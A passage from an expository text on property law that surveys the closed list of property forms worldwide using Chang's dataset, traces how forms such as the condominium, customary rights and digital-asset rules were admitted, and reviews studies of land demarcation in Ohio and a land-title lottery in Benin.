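Most of the examples so far come from England, the United States and a few European countries. If a closed list saves strangers effort wherever people trade property, other countries should tend to have one too. Rudden thought in 1987 that they did, based only on the legal systems he knew. Yun-chien Chang, a property scholar at Cornell Law School, has since spent almost ten years compiling a dataset on the property law of most of the world.

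### How common the closed list is

Chang's *Property Law* (2023) covers 156 jurisdictions. Most are countries, but some are places with their own property law, such as Scotland, Quebec and New York. For each one, Chang answered 279 yes-or-no questions about its rules. The answers describe the law as of 2018, except for China, where he used the 2020 civil code. Earlier publications used smaller versions of the dataset. *Drawing the Legal Family Tree* (Chang, Garoupa and Wells, 2020), for example, used 170 questions and 129 jurisdictions.

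The book's chapter on the closed list, *Limited Number of Limited Property Rights* (2023), reports that about a quarter of jurisdictions adopt the rule expressly and many others implicitly. An earlier article, Chang and Smith's *Convergence and Divergence in Systems of Property Law* (2019), found a higher share, with an express rule in 50 of 119 jurisdictions (42%).

The article left out 36 jurisdictions whose property law Chang might not have identified fully, and many of these may have no express rule. But the larger sample can't explain the whole difference, because even if every jurisdiction he added lacked an express rule, the share would be 50 out of 156, or 32%, which is more than a quarter. Chang presumably reclassified some of the original 50, so the exact share is uncertain.

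Countries that follow the rule implicitly are harder to count. Norway and South Africa officially have an open list, yet Chang and Smith describe both as quite strictly closed in practice. In Spain, people can register any property right in land, but an office within the registry decides whether a right counts as a property right. Registrars are reluctant to accept new forms, though they have accepted some.

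Written law can also be stricter than practice, since some courts accept customary forms despite a strict code. Chang acknowledges that he may have misclassified countries for such reasons, and he hopes to start a wiki where others can correct the coding. Contributors would first have to agree on what counts as an implicit closed list. If Norway counts as closed because new forms rarely appear there, then so does any country where nobody tries to create one, even if its courts would accept it.

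### Which forms recur

Chang and Smith also checked the 119 jurisdictions for 26 types of right that fall short of full ownership. Most jurisdictions had around ten of these. The table lists the most common types, along with condominiums and future interests, which Chang and Smith discuss separately.

| Form | What its holder has | Jurisdictions that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Easement | A limited use of someone else's land | 99% |
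| Mortgage of land | A claim on land as security for a debt | 98% |
| Pledge of movable things | A claim on goods as security for a debt | 97% |
| Pledge of rights | A claim on a right, such as money that a third person owes | 82% |
| Usufruct | The use of someone else's property and the income from it, often for life | 82% |
| Right of retention | For a repairer or warehouse, the right to keep goods until the owner pays | 76% |
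| Condominium | Ownership of a flat, with a share in the common parts of the building | 75% |
| Future interest | A present right to have the property later | 8% (13 of 155) |

Ruth could therefore mortgage her house or give a neighbour a right of way almost anywhere. North Korea is the extreme exception, since its civil code contains none of the 26 rights.

The typical total of ten fits Rudden's count of fewer than a dozen, but some of this agreement comes from how Chang and Smith counted. They left out a few forms that exist in only one or two countries, where local inventions would show up, though they think this lowers the totals only slightly. They also grouped rights by function, so an English land charge and a German *Reallast* count as the same form. This makes sense for comparing what owners can do, but a buyer who moves from London to Berlin would still have to learn new rules.

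The figure for future interests, by contrast, makes countries look more different than they are. If Ruth leaves her house to her brother for life and then to her niece, the niece has a future interest while the brother is alive. In a typical civil-law country Ruth couldn't do this, but she could make the niece the owner at once and give the brother a usufruct, which would still let him live in the house until he died.

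### Fewer bricks to build with

Chang argues that a closed list is generally efficient because unusual rights raise costs for outsiders, a point Merrill and Smith also make. Chang compares the standard rights to Lego bricks, which people can combine in many ways, so owners don't need many types.

The survey shows a problem with applying this argument worldwide. Merrill and Smith thought frustration costs were low partly because American owners can use trusts and can add one future interest to another. Chang and Smith pointed out in 2015 that most civil-law systems don't provide for formal future interests, and that their trusts are less flexible and work as contracts. The later survey figures also show that the American tools are unusual. All 13 jurisdictions with future interests have a common-law heritage, and the trust as a form of property follows the same divide between common-law and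 other systems.

An owner in a civil-law country therefore has fewer building blocks to combine, and a closed list probably frustrates more people there. Yet civil-law countries have the most explicit versions of the rule. In Merrill and Smith's model, higher frustration costs should lead to a longer list of forms. Anyone could check whether civil-law lists are longer with Chang's published data, but a longer list might only reflect the civil-law habit of writing forms down.

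Chang also argues that future interests need not be hard for outsiders to understand. If he is right, information costs don't explain why most of the world doesn't recognise them. Chang and Smith's explanation is that recognising future interests would disturb the civil-law idea of ownership, on which many other rules depend.

### Structure and style

That explanation is part of a broader theory about which parts of property law become similar across countries. Chang and Smith distinguish the structure of property law from its style. Structure is the way the law groups problems and the basic tools it uses, such as the owner's right to keep others out. Style is how a particular country does this. For example, one country may treat a lease as a right in rem and another may treat it as a contract that the law protects against outsiders, though the tenant may notice no difference.

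Chang and Smith predicted that structure would be similar everywhere, because finding out who owns what takes time and effort in every country. They expected style to vary most in rules that many other rules depend on, since lawmakers can't change such a rule without affecting the others. Largely independent rules are easier to change, so countries are more able to adopt the same ones.

Chang and Smith looked at how many jurisdictions had the same rule in 2015. A proper test would need data on how each country's law changed over several decades, and no such data exist.

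The results broadly matched their predictions. In 108 of the 119 jurisdictions, someone who occupies land in the honest belief that it is theirs can eventually become its owner. The same number have a rule that can protect a person who unknowingly buys goods from someone who didn't own them. Chang and Smith treat both rules as structure because they deal with the difficulty of checking who owns a thing. Their example of rules that stand alone is the spread of the condominium. In 77% of jurisdictions, physical division is the preferred way to split co-owned property between its owners, but a sale is allowed.

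Rules about sales, which are tied to many other rules, vary much more. A contract by itself transfers ownership of goods in 49% of jurisdictions, while 42% require delivery at least sometimes. For land, 53% require registration and 12% need only a contract. In another 31%, including France and Japan, the contract makes the buyer the owner as against the seller, but the buyer has to register for that ownership to hold against third parties. Nearly all buyers in both countries register anyway, so a strict requirement would change little in practice, and neither country shows any sign of adopting one.

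The predictions are hard to disprove, however, because almost any area of law will look similar across countries when described broadly and varied when described in detail. Chang and Smith count having some rule on sales as structure, and the content of that rule as style. For example, an express closed-list rule in 42% of jurisdictions is part of their evidence that countries agree, while a rule on goods that 49% share is evidence that they don't. They can fairly answer that many more jurisdictions follow the closed list without stating it, but their claim then depends on the jurisdictions that are hardest to count.

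Stand-alone rules don't always converge either. The law on finding lost property still differs from country to country, which Chang and Smith attribute to how little countries would gain from agreeing on it.

Chang's findings on co-ownership support Smith's idea of property as a set of modules. Chang reports that in every country, a co-owner can evict an outsider without the others' consent. Countries differ on whether co-owners need a majority, a larger majority or unanimity to manage the property, but these rules mostly concern the co-owners rather than outsiders.

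### Agreement by inheritance

Efficiency is only one possible reason for similar laws. The legal scholar Taisu Zhang objects that a survey of written law can show only that lawmakers agree. He argues that they may agree because of intellectual fashion, prestige or force. European thinkers developed a shared view of property in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and European empires then spread it around the world.

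Zhang anticipates the reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if empires had spread the most efficient rules. He answers that Chang's idea of efficiency assumes that people trade rationally and that institutions apply the law roughly as written. These assumptions may hold in most Western countries, but he doubts that they hold in many developing ones.

Chang's data show how much countries have copied property law from one another. In the book's opening chapter, *Property Law around the World*, he used an algorithm to group 136 jurisdictions by how many of the 279 questions their laws differed on. Former French colonies ended up close to France, and former Portuguese colonies close to Portugal. *Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws* (Chang, Chilton and colleagues, 2024) compared several areas of law and found that countries with a shared colonial past have more similar laws.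 The effect was about twice as large for countries with the same former coloniser as for countries that shared only a common-law or civil-law tradition.

A count of jurisdictions therefore overstates how many chose a rule independently. If Portugal wrote a rule into its code, and Angola, Mozambique and Cape Verde inherited it, the dataset counts all four, though only Portugal made an independent decision.

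No two of the 136 jurisdictions differ on more than 35% of the questions, but the scores can overstate how similar their property law is. Chang coded a missing rule as a no, and two noes count as agreement. With one exception, he included only jurisdictions with at least 25 yes answers. Two jurisdictions with 25 yes answers each, only one of them in common, would differ on 48 questions and still score as 83% similar.

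Chang and Smith list borrowing, whether voluntary or forced, among the causes of convergence. In *Never Enough*, Chang (2024) responds to three reviewers of the book, including Merrill but not Zhang. A defender of the efficiency explanation could point out that most former colonies have had decades to repeal a rule that didn't suit them. But Chang and Smith's own theory weakens this defence. They argue that countries keep rules on which much else depends even when another rule would serve as well. A closed list in a civil code is such a rule, so its survival may show only that it is hard to remove.

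### Efficient rules and rich countries

Countries with more efficient property rules might be expected to do better economically. Klerman (2025), in *Efficiency & Diversity*, ran a rough test of this. Chang identifies one rule as the most efficient for most of the issues in the book, so Klerman counted how many of these rules each jurisdiction had. None had more than three. The top five were Argentina, Bolivia, the Czech Republic, Macau and Venezuela, which as a group are not the world's most successful economies.

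The correlation between a jurisdiction's count and its income per head was 0.018, and the correlation with economic growth was 0.021, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without Macau, a small territory whose economy depends largely on gambling, both figures were slightly negative.

Klerman cautions that the count does not distinguish a rule that is nearly the best from a terrible one, and that national income leaves out the personal value people attach to what they own. He adds that many of the rules deal with rare problems, such as land with no access to a road. He suspects that protection from confiscation and cheap transfers matter much more. Merrill and Smith argue that a closed list makes transfers cheaper, so Klerman's result is not strong evidence against their theory.

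Klerman also doubts that the same rule is best in every country. For land with no access to a road, Chang prefers to let the court choose the path that does the neighbours least damage and set the compensation. Burundi, Guatemala, Laos and Paraguay use the shortest path instead. Klerman thinks this may be better where judges are overworked or corrupt, because a simple rule leaves less room for mistakes and bribes. In Sarnoff's terms, the shortest-path rule has a lower application cost. If the same reasoning applies to the list of property forms, a country with weak courts may need a shorter list than a country with good ones, and countries would have no single best number to converge on.

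None of these surveys measured the effort that a closed list is supposed to save. A researcher could compare how long buyers' lawyers take to check a title in Norway, where the list is formally open, and in Germany, where it is closed, but differences in the two countries' registries, courts or habits might explain the result. Following one country before and after it changed its list would be more informative. Chang's data can't support that comparison, because they record each jurisdiction's law at a single date and leave out the new property book of Belgium's civil code, which took effect in 2021.

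## How new property forms have been admitted

The histories of individual forms cover some of what Chang's survey leaves out. They record who admitted each form, what people had been unable to do before, and how strangers could find out about the new right. They also allow a rough check on the prediction that legal systems recognise more forms once registries or other notice make rights easier to detect.

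### Owning a flat

Someone who buys a flat usually wants to be able to sell it, mortgage it and leave it to her children, as the owner of a house can. Older American forms gave her only part of this. A co-owner of the whole building had a share but no particular flat, and any other co-owner could ask a court for partition. A buyer with a long lease still had a landlord. In a housing co-operative, a company owned the building, and each resident held shares in the company and a lease of one flat. A single mortgage often covered the whole building, so a resident who paid on time could still suffer if her neighbours fell behind.

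Civil-law countries had long recognised the condominium, in which each resident owns a flat outright. Hansmann and Kraakman report that American law accepted it only in 1961, and largely by luck, since nobody foresaw how important it would become. It then spread quickly through the housing market. Strangers could detect it with little new help, because a buyer of a flat could search the same land records as a buyer of a house.

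Those records may have made the American condominium possible, but they were much older than it, so they can't explain why it arrived in 1961. Its rapid spread is some evidence against Merrill and Smith's view that frustration costs are fairly low because people can combine existing forms. The co-operative was such a combination, and if it had served residents nearly as well, few builders would have switched to the condominium. But rising demand for flats or favourable tax rules could explain some of the growth. England still rejected the condominium when Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in 2001, and English buyers managed with long leases.

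### Borrowing against a loom

A weaver who borrows against her loom needs to keep using it. The traditional pledge doesn't allow this, because the lender holds the loom until she repays. Strangers can see from his possession that he may have a claim, and she can't easily sell a loom she doesn't have. If she mortgaged the loom and kept it in her workshop, a buyer or a second lender would see no sign of the claim.

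Public filing gave these strangers a record to check, and the law then relaxed its limits on the types of security lenders could take. In the United States, most of the rules are now in Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states enact.

Hansmann and Kraakman's explanation applies here because someone buying a second-hand loom has to search the registry anyway, so checking for new kinds of terms takes her little extra effort.

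This history fits the prediction well, but it also shows that the number of forms is a poor measure of freedom. Article 9 absorbed older devices, such as the chattel mortgage (a mortgage of movable goods), into one broad form, so the number of forms fell while borrowers and lenders had more choice. Chang and Smith accept that a model of the best number of forms must also account for how complex each form's content is.

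In finance, by contrast, lawmakers gave the parties more freedom while reducing the notice strangers received. *Property Without Law*, by Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, describes changes to bankruptcy codes in the early 2000s that let people pledge financial assets without registering the pledge. The changes made this collateral much easier to trade, but they also increased the risk to the financial system and shifted losses to outsiders.

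### Customs that courts let in

Civil-law countries have fewer forms to combine. Chang and Smith think these countries would have too few if only legislatures could add more, and they describe custom as a safety valve. South Korea's civil code of 1958 and a 2009 amendment to Taiwan's code let customary law create property forms. Japan's code does not, but Japanese courts have recognised customary rights anyway.

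| Form | What it gives its holder | How it got in |
|---|---|---|
| Emphyteusis (France) | Long-term use of someone else's land, usually for farming or building | The Civil Code left it out, courts later allowed it, and a rural code listed it in 1902 |
| Line-of-credit mortgage (Japan and Taiwan) | Security for a debt that rises and falls | Japan added this customary form to its code in 1971; in Taiwan, ministries promoted it |
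| Commercial pledge (Taiwan) | A pawnbroker's claim on pawned goods | Taiwan's Supreme Court accepted it |
| Gravesite right (South Korea) | The use of someone else's land for a grave | Courts recognised the custom |
| Hot-spring right (Japan) | The use of a hot spring | Courts recognised the custom |
| *Chengbao* (China) | A farmer's right to work a plot of collective land | Eighteen farmers divided their land by contract in 1978; statutes recognised the practice in 2002 and 2007 |

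Officials did more than judges to bring the line-of-credit mortgage into Taiwan. The Ministry of Finance asked all banks to accept it, land registrars had to register it, and the Ministry of Justice asked the lower courts not to interfere. Strangers could find it in the land registry, and it differed only slightly from the ordinary mortgage they already knew. Familiarity also helped the emphyteusis gain acceptance in France, because it came from Roman law.

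Chang and Smith's most detailed case concerns illegal buildings in Taiwan. Ownership of a building passes only by registration, and since the 1960s registrars have accepted only buildings with the proper permits. Many people built without permits anyway and sold the buildings. Even the Constitutional Court had its office in an illegal building. At the end of 2013, about 590,000 reported illegal buildings and extensions were awaiting demolition.

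Taiwan's Supreme Court held that the builder could not transfer ownership of the building but could sell a "right of de facto disposal" over it. The original question was whether a buyer could pull the building down without owing the builder damages. Later decisions gave buyers the right to use the building much as an owner would, though banks remained reluctant to lend against it.

A stranger can detect this right by seeing who occupies the building and holds the keys, or by asking the seller for a certificate from the tax authority, which taxes illegal buildings and keeps its own register of them. The Supreme Court never made occupation or the certificate a condition of the right.

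The right is also only partly a right in rem, because it does not bind the creditors of an earlier seller. Suppose Wei builds an illegal house and sells it to Lin, who sells it to Mei. If Wei goes bankrupt, his creditors can have the house auctioned, and Mei cannot stop them even though she lives there. Many buyers in her position have sued and lost.

Chang and Smith expect courts to accept a custom more readily when it binds few people, strangers can understand it without learning much, and it solves an important problem. They expect courts to simplify a custom that is too local before accepting it. In the mining camps of the American West, for example, a miner could work a "spot" undisturbed by the others, who knew roughly how far a spot extended. Courts turned this into a right over the whole of a marked claim, which outsiders could identify more easily.

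These expectations are sensible but hard to test, because anyone can find in hindsight that a successful custom was useful and easy to understand. Mei's case fits them less well. Wei's creditors could consult the tax register as easily as a buyer could, and protection would be valuable to Mei, yet the courts refuse it. Chang and Smith attribute the court's original caution to the strict wording of the civil code before 2009, which suggests that the text of a code can matter as well as the effort of getting information.

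Formally opening the list seems to add few new forms. Chang and Smith wrote in 2015 that Spain and Scotland, whose lists are officially open, had recognised no new property right since 1840, although they mention in a later article that Spanish registrars have accepted some. South African courts ask whether the parties meant to bind later owners and whether the right takes something away from ownership of the land, and the country has not seen a large increase in forms. Most of the new forms in this group come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and France, which have or once had a more or less closed list.

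### A new thing or a new kind of right?

People who hold bitcoin want to be able to recover stolen coins and borrow against the ones they have, much as people who own watches do. A bitcoin exists as an entry on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and only someone with the right secret key can transfer it. Strangers could easily learn of transfers from this record before legislatures acted, but lawyers were unsure whether anyone could own such an entry.

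A legislature can apply existing property rights to a new kind of thing, so that a person can own a bitcoin in the same way as a piano. It adds to the closed list of property forms only when it creates a new type of right, such as a right to the bitcoin on Mondays.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that drafts model rules for private law, dealt with new things in its principles on digital assets, whose main rule is that such assets can be the subject of property rights. The principles cover only assets that someone can control, which means roughly that the person can enjoy nearly all the benefit, prevent others from doing so and pass these powers on. *The Emergence of Principles and Best Practices on Digital Assets* notes that UNIDROIT's Governing Council adopted the principles in May 2023, and that they often leave questions to "other law". A country can therefore adopt them and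 keep its own list of property rights.

Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code is more detailed. It covers "controllable electronic records", which include cryptocurrencies, electronic promissory notes and non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital tokens often linked to works of art. The D.C. Council's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendment Act of 2024* (2024) enacts one version. Its definition of control resembles UNIDROIT's. The holder must have the powers described above and be able to identify herself as having them, for instance by a cryptographic key.

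Article 12's rule for buyers is almost the opposite of the filing system for looms. Suppose Ruth borrows against a bitcoin, and the bank files a notice but leaves her in sole control of the coin. She then sells it to Clara. If Clara pays, obtains control in good faith and doesn't know of the bank's claim, she takes the coin free of it. The bank's filing doesn't count as notice, so Clara doesn't need to search for it. To protect its claim, the bank has to take control of the coin, much as a pawnbroker takes possession of a watch.

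If a token supposedly represents a house, a buyer who meets the same conditions takes the token free of other people's claims, but Article 12 does not remove claims on the house.

Apart from its rules on purchase, Article 12 leaves other law to determine whether someone acquires a right in a record and what that right is, so it doesn't supply a new list of rights either. It comes closest to changing the content of an existing right in its rules on certain debts tied to a record. The debtor can generally pay whoever controls the record, and a good-faith buyer can take the debt itself free of other claims. Paper promissory notes have long worked in a similar way.

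Most American states have now adopted these rules. New York joined 32 other states and the District of Columbia in December 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets*, 2025). New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments*, 2026).

English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as a watch, and things in action, such as a debt, which the holder can enforce only by going to court. A bitcoin did not fit comfortably into either group. Under the only operative section of the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, falling outside both groups no longer by itself prevents something from being property in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

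The Act does not define a third category or name any asset that would belong in one. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body whose draft the Act closely follows, explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that courts will decide where the category ends and what rights attach to things in it. English judges had already treated cryptoassets as property in several cases, mostly when granting temporary orders over stolen ones, so the Act largely confirmed what they were doing.

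Early commentary has emphasised how much the Act leaves open. *Three Months On* (2026), a March note from the barristers' chambers 3PB, describes the Act as removing an obstacle without defining a category. The note also discusses tokens in a computer game, which give no enforceable rights outside the game but have a value that players recognise. McCay (2026), in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation*, objects that the Act does not explain what the "thing" is or what rights its owner has. Courts have tended to describe a digital asset by the transactions it allows its holder to make. McCay argues that on this approach such assets are best treated as things in action, in which case the third category might not cover the crypto-tokens it was mainly meant for.

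None of the three texts clearly adds a new type of property right, though English courts could still develop one. The Law Commission's recommendations on using crypto-tokens as collateral, which were under consideration when the Act passed, seem more likely to affect the list of property rights.

Recognising a new kind of thing as property still affects strangers, because it gives everyone something else they must not interfere with. The burden is probably small for bitcoin. Someone without the key can't normally transfer a coin, so an honest stranger is unlikely to take one by accident.

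### Terms that travel in code

Nora, the sculptor, could bind later owners of her bronze through a chain of promises, but the chain failed if one owner forgot to bind the next. Bechtold and colleagues argue that software can maintain such a chain for digital assets. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. An artist can attach one to an NFT to receive a share of the price at every resale, and the program applies the same term to each new buyer.

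European artists have a resale right by statute. The royalty starts at 4% for sales up to €50,000 and falls in steps to 0.25% on the part of a price above €500,000, with a maximum of €12,500. Artists cannot waive the right or choose a different rate. Bechtold and colleagues note that American law gives artists no such property right, but an artist who uses a smart contract can set any rate buyers will accept.

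OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace during the boom of 2021 and 2022, offered a standard contract of this kind. Within months, people had found a way to avoid the royalty. A buyer could put the token inside a new token that had no royalty term, then sell the new one on a platform that charged no fee. The original token had not technically changed hands, so the program collected nothing. OpenSea stopped collecting royalties in February 2024, after the market had declined and the American securities regulator had taken enforcement action. A newer technical standard lets artists block sales on platforms that charge no royalty.

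The second-token trick shows how a coded term differs from a right in rem. A European artist can claim her royalty from the final buyer regardless of the earlier contracts, whereas the original smart contract worked only if people transferred the token in the expected way.

Tokens linked to land depend more heavily on ordinary property law. In October 2022, a house in Columbia, South Carolina, was sold for $175,000 through an NFT that represented ownership of the company that owned the house. RealT, a startup, divides houses among many investors in a similar way. The investors can sell or borrow against their tokens without the formalities of a land transfer, but they can't demand partition as co-owners could. Because the land still has an ordinary owner, these schemes look more like Merrill and Smith's combinations of existing forms than new ones.

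Code also can't easily remove rights that outsiders already have. Some groups pool money in a decentralised autonomous organisation, a fund run through smart contracts. A member's personal creditors can sell his token, but the program can stop them from forcing a liquidation of the fund. But it can't give members limited liability, and courts tend to treat them as partners and hold them liable for the fund's debts.

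Bechtold and colleagues think that public ledgers justify a wider range of property rights because they make rights easier to verify. They are less sure that the argument for standard forms has weakened, because people still have to understand the terms they find. Most buyers would presumably find a term written in program code harder to read than one in a deed.

### Did cheaper notice come first?

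Bechtold and colleagues state that land registries historically made notice easier and expanded the list of property rights. But one of their sources for this is the article in which Merrill and Smith made the prediction, so their statement adds little independent support for it.

The order of events fits the prediction in several of these histories. Land records preceded the condominium, and blockchains preceded the laws on digital assets. But land records had existed for too long to explain the condominium's timing, and the digital asset laws mostly added new things that can be owned, not new types of right. The connection is closer for security over goods, but causation may not run only from registry to form. Lenders who want a new form have a reason to press for a registry, so their demand could produce both.

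Chang and Smith point out that Germany and Taiwan combined reliable land registries with strict versions of the closed list. Their registrars have to give a definitive answer about who holds which rights, and a strict list saves them from investigating unusual ones. So although a registry makes a new property form easier for buyers to find, it may also give officials a reason to reject it.

The histories more clearly support the weaker claim that strangers usually had some way to detect a form by the time lawmakers or courts accepted it. Registries were one way, and possession and familiarity sometimes helped too. Even this claim rests mainly on successful forms that scholars picked to illustrate their theories. A fairer test would include easily detected rights that the law refused. Baffi's comparison offers one candidate, a restriction on land that benefits no other land, which France and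 Italy refuse even though they have public land records.

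## Natural, field and laboratory experiments on clear property lines

Experiments can show what would have happened without a property form, which the history of a successful form cannot. Researchers have compared people who faced clear property lines with similar people who faced vaguer ones. The largest comparison is a natural experiment in Ohio, where two governments divided neighbouring land in different ways.

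### Two ways to divide Ohio

After the Revolutionary War, Virginia gave up most of its claims to land north of the Ohio River but kept 4.2 million acres there for its veterans. In this district, a veteran or anyone who had bought his entitlement could choose his land, mark its edges on trees and other landmarks, and hire a surveyor. The Hartford deed with the bear used the same system, which lawyers call metes and bounds.

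In 1785 Congress chose a different system for the federal land around the district. Surveyors divided the land into squares six miles wide, and each square into 36 numbered sections of one square mile, before the government sold it. Every parcel had an address in the grid, so a buyer in Philadelphia could tell its shape, size and position from the address without going to Ohio.

*The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Institutions* (Libecap and Lueck, 2009) compared 39 counties in and around the district. The soil, slopes and streams were similar under both systems, and politicians had drawn the boundary between the two systems before settlement. The table gives the main results for the nineteenth century.

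| Outcome | Land marked out by landmarks, compared with the grid |
|---|---|
| Land value per acre | 10 to 13% lower across townships; 21% lower among 456 farms in one county |
| Transfers of land | Nearly 50% fewer |
| Mortgages | No significant difference |
| Length of road for the area | 24% lower |
| Property disputes in the Ohio Supreme Court | 12.5 per 1,000 parcels, against 0.7 under the grid |

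Part of the difference in land value has little to do with what buyers knew. Roads could follow the straight edges of parcels in the grid, and good roads raise the value of land no matter how easy a parcel is to identify. The gap across townships fell from 13% to 10% when Libecap and Lueck allowed for roads. They think the 21% is probably too high, because the district's side of that county had more swamp than their data showed.

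The figure for transfers may also be too high. The regression behind it appears to use logarithms, in which case its coefficient of −0.486 means a fall of about 38%, which is still large. The result for mortgages is harder to explain. Libecap and Lueck expected to find more mortgages under the grid and did not, even though a bank has to identify the land it lends against just as a buyer does.

The court cases show how vague boundaries caused trouble. Owners in the district often described a parcel by reference to the one next to it. In *Porter v. Robb* (1835), a surveyor found that one man's upper line was twenty poles, or 110 yards, too far up a creek. This pushed his neighbour onto the next man's land, and a fourth man, whose claim began at that man's corner, had to move as well. The mistake about one parcel affected three others, whereas Smith describes property as modules that people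 can deal with one at a time.

The dispute rates are based on about 86 cases from the district and 44 from the rest of the state. Only about ten of the 86 were ordinary boundary disputes, which were four times as common in the district as under the grid. Most of the others were about whether a claim or its survey was valid. Much of the grid's benefit therefore seems to have come from surveying the land before anyone could claim it, which a government can do without making the parcels square. The district's parcels were also larger, and its dispute rate was about ten times as high as elsewhere when measured by area, rather than eighteen times.

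Ohio also offers some evidence on whether people standardise without being told to. On flat land, claimants in the district often chose rectangular or even square parcels, which are convenient to farm, but they did not align them with their neighbours' parcels. Boundary directions varied about ten times as much as under the grid, and odd scraps of land remained where groups of parcels met. A claimant got the full benefit of a convenient shape but shared the benefit of alignment with his neighbours. This is close to what Merrill and Smith would expect.

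Large landowners behaved differently. The Holland Land Company, which bought 3.3 million acres in New York to divide and resell, laid out its own grid. Like the owner of all hundred watches, it bore the whole loss from any confusion among buyers.

Libecap and Lueck (2011) report in the journal version, *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions*, that the effects have lasted into the twenty-first century. The economist Paul Romer summarises their work in *The Lasting Effect of the Initial Allocation of Land* and puts the present gap at 30% for flat land.

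It is hard to know how much of the present gap comes from the original boundaries. In 1850 the district's counties had about 261,000 people and the neighbouring ones about 340,000. By 1950 the figures were about 393,000 and 1.13 million, and no major city had grown up in the district. Libecap and Lueck think poorer roads and disputed titles helped cause this. That is plausible, but once a city exists, it raises the price of nearby land for many other reasons.

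The study is about the location of rights more than their content. Farmers inside and outside the district could own, lease or mortgage their land in the same ways, so the number of property forms played no part. The study also concerns buyers much more than passers-by. Sarnoff argues that landmarks suit people on foot, but Libecap and Lueck have no trespass data to test this.

### The grid in rugged country

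The Ohio land was fairly flat, which suits a grid. Libecap, Lueck and O'Grady (2011), in *Large-Scale Institutional Changes*, looked at rougher country by studying which British colonies, and territories that grew out of them, adopted a grid. Of the 32 places they covered in North America, Australia and New Zealand, five had a uniform grid, including South Australia and the American federal lands. Thirteen let settlers define their own parcels. The other 14 had mixed systems, in which surveyors usually marked out the land before settlement but the parcels could vary in shape and size.

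New Zealand shows why a colony might choose a mixed system. The New Zealand Company planned a grid, which worked to some degree on the flat land of Canterbury. Elsewhere, hills and other natural features made it expensive to mark out squares. Otago adopted a central survey with clear boundaries and addresses but irregular parcels, and the rest of New Zealand had followed by 1876.

The statistics fit this account. Each extra point on a measure of slope was associated with a fall of about 12 percentage points in the chance that a place had a uniform grid, and about 17 points among the 19 places with a grid or a mixed system. The average slope was 1.1 in places with a grid and 2.4 in places with a mixed system.

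This is evidence that uniformity has a cost, but Libecap and colleagues infer the cost from the fact that people in rugged places avoided the grid, and do not measure how much a grid would have cost there. With only five grids in the sample, one or two different decisions could have changed the result. They also measured slope only within 50 miles of the first British settlement, which may not represent a territory as large as the American federal lands.

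A square parcel on a hillside imposes what Merrill and Smith call a frustration cost. A mixed system avoids much of it by keeping the survey but not requiring square parcels. Hansmann and Kraakman favour a similar compromise for property rights, with reliable notice but flexible terms.

### A lottery for land titles

In 2010 and 2011, the government of Benin used a public lottery to choose which rural villages would get formal land titles. Of the 576 eligible villages that applied, 294 won. In those villages, surveyors recorded who held which rights, marked out the parcels and entered them in a public registry. Owners could then prove their rights in a state court. The other 282 villages kept their customary land rights, under which local authorities settled disputes.

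Ten years later, Fabbri, Dari-Mattiacci and Rizzolli tested whether the titles had changed how people treated other people's property. *Strangers' property* (2024) describes visits to 32 of the villages, half of them with titles. In each village they picked nine men and nine women at random from a group of volunteers, with no more than one person per household.

Each player went into a room with two envelopes. The player's own envelope was empty. The other belonged to an anonymous person from a different village and held ten tokens, worth about 85 US cents in total. The player could move any number of tokens into the empty envelope before sealing both. Nobody watched, and the owner could not retaliate. Each player made a second decision about the tokens of someone in the same village. All the players decided as the taker, but the researchers carried out the decisions of only half the players.

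Players in villages without titles took an average of 4.96 tokens from people in other villages, while players in titled villages took 4.36, or 12% fewer. The difference rose to about one token when the researchers left out people in titled villages who owned no land under the scheme and people elsewhere who had obtained a title another way. This comparison is less reliable because the lottery did not decide who owned land within a village.

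People took fewer tokens from their own neighbours, 3.76 in villages without titles and 3.34 in titled ones. Two of the researchers had found a similar effect in other villages in 2017, and this part of the study replicated it. Players took 1.19 more tokens from outsiders than from neighbours in villages without titles and 1.02 more in titled ones, a small difference that could be due to chance. Titles seem to have made people respect outsiders' property more without making them favour their own village any less.

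The effect came mainly from people with higher incomes, who took 5.52 tokens in villages without titles and 4.51 in villages with them. Poorer people took slightly more in the titled villages, though that difference was not significant. The effect was also clearer among people who lived near a paved road, for whom going to court is easier. They expected a land case to cost about 382,000 CFA francs, while people farther away expected 1,233,000. Among those near a road, 41% knew someone who had taken a land dispute to a state court, compared with 9% of the others.

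Fabbri and his co-authors tested several explanations:

- **Money, schooling and disputes.** People in titled villages were no richer, and allowing for education or past conflicts over land barely changed the result.
- **Honesty.** Players rolled a die ten times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average about 3.5. The average was 3.83 in titled villages and 3.88 in the others, so people exaggerated about equally.
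- **Generosity.** Players gave almost the same amount to a charity outside the village whether or not they had titles.
- **Respect for work.** Some owners had earned their tokens by pushing 200 toothpicks through a small hole in a box within ten minutes. Players took fewer tokens from outsiders who had earned them (4.27) than from those who had simply received them (5.05), but titles reduced taking by a similar amount in both cases.

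They found a little more support for the idea that titles make people readier to accept an arrangement that favours someone else. In another game, two players each chose one of three colours and earned money only if their choices matched. One colour paid 700 to the first player and 100 to the second, another did the reverse, and the third paid 200 to each. In some rounds, the researchers covered the table with a cloth in orange, the colour that favoured the first player. In villages without titles, 67% of second players still chose the colour that paid them most, compared with 55% in titled villages. But players who coordinated successfully in this game did not take significantly fewer tokens in the other game.

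Because of the lottery, this is good evidence that formal property rights can change how people treat outsiders, at least when less than a dollar is at stake. It is much weaker evidence for the information-cost theory, because every player in both groups of villages could see that the tokens were in someone else's envelope. Titles did not make it easier to tell whose they were.

The reform also combined several changes, including maps, a registry, easier proof in court and a new type of right, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Formal titles replaced customary rights, but the number of property forms was the same in every group of villages.

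### Taking from a computer

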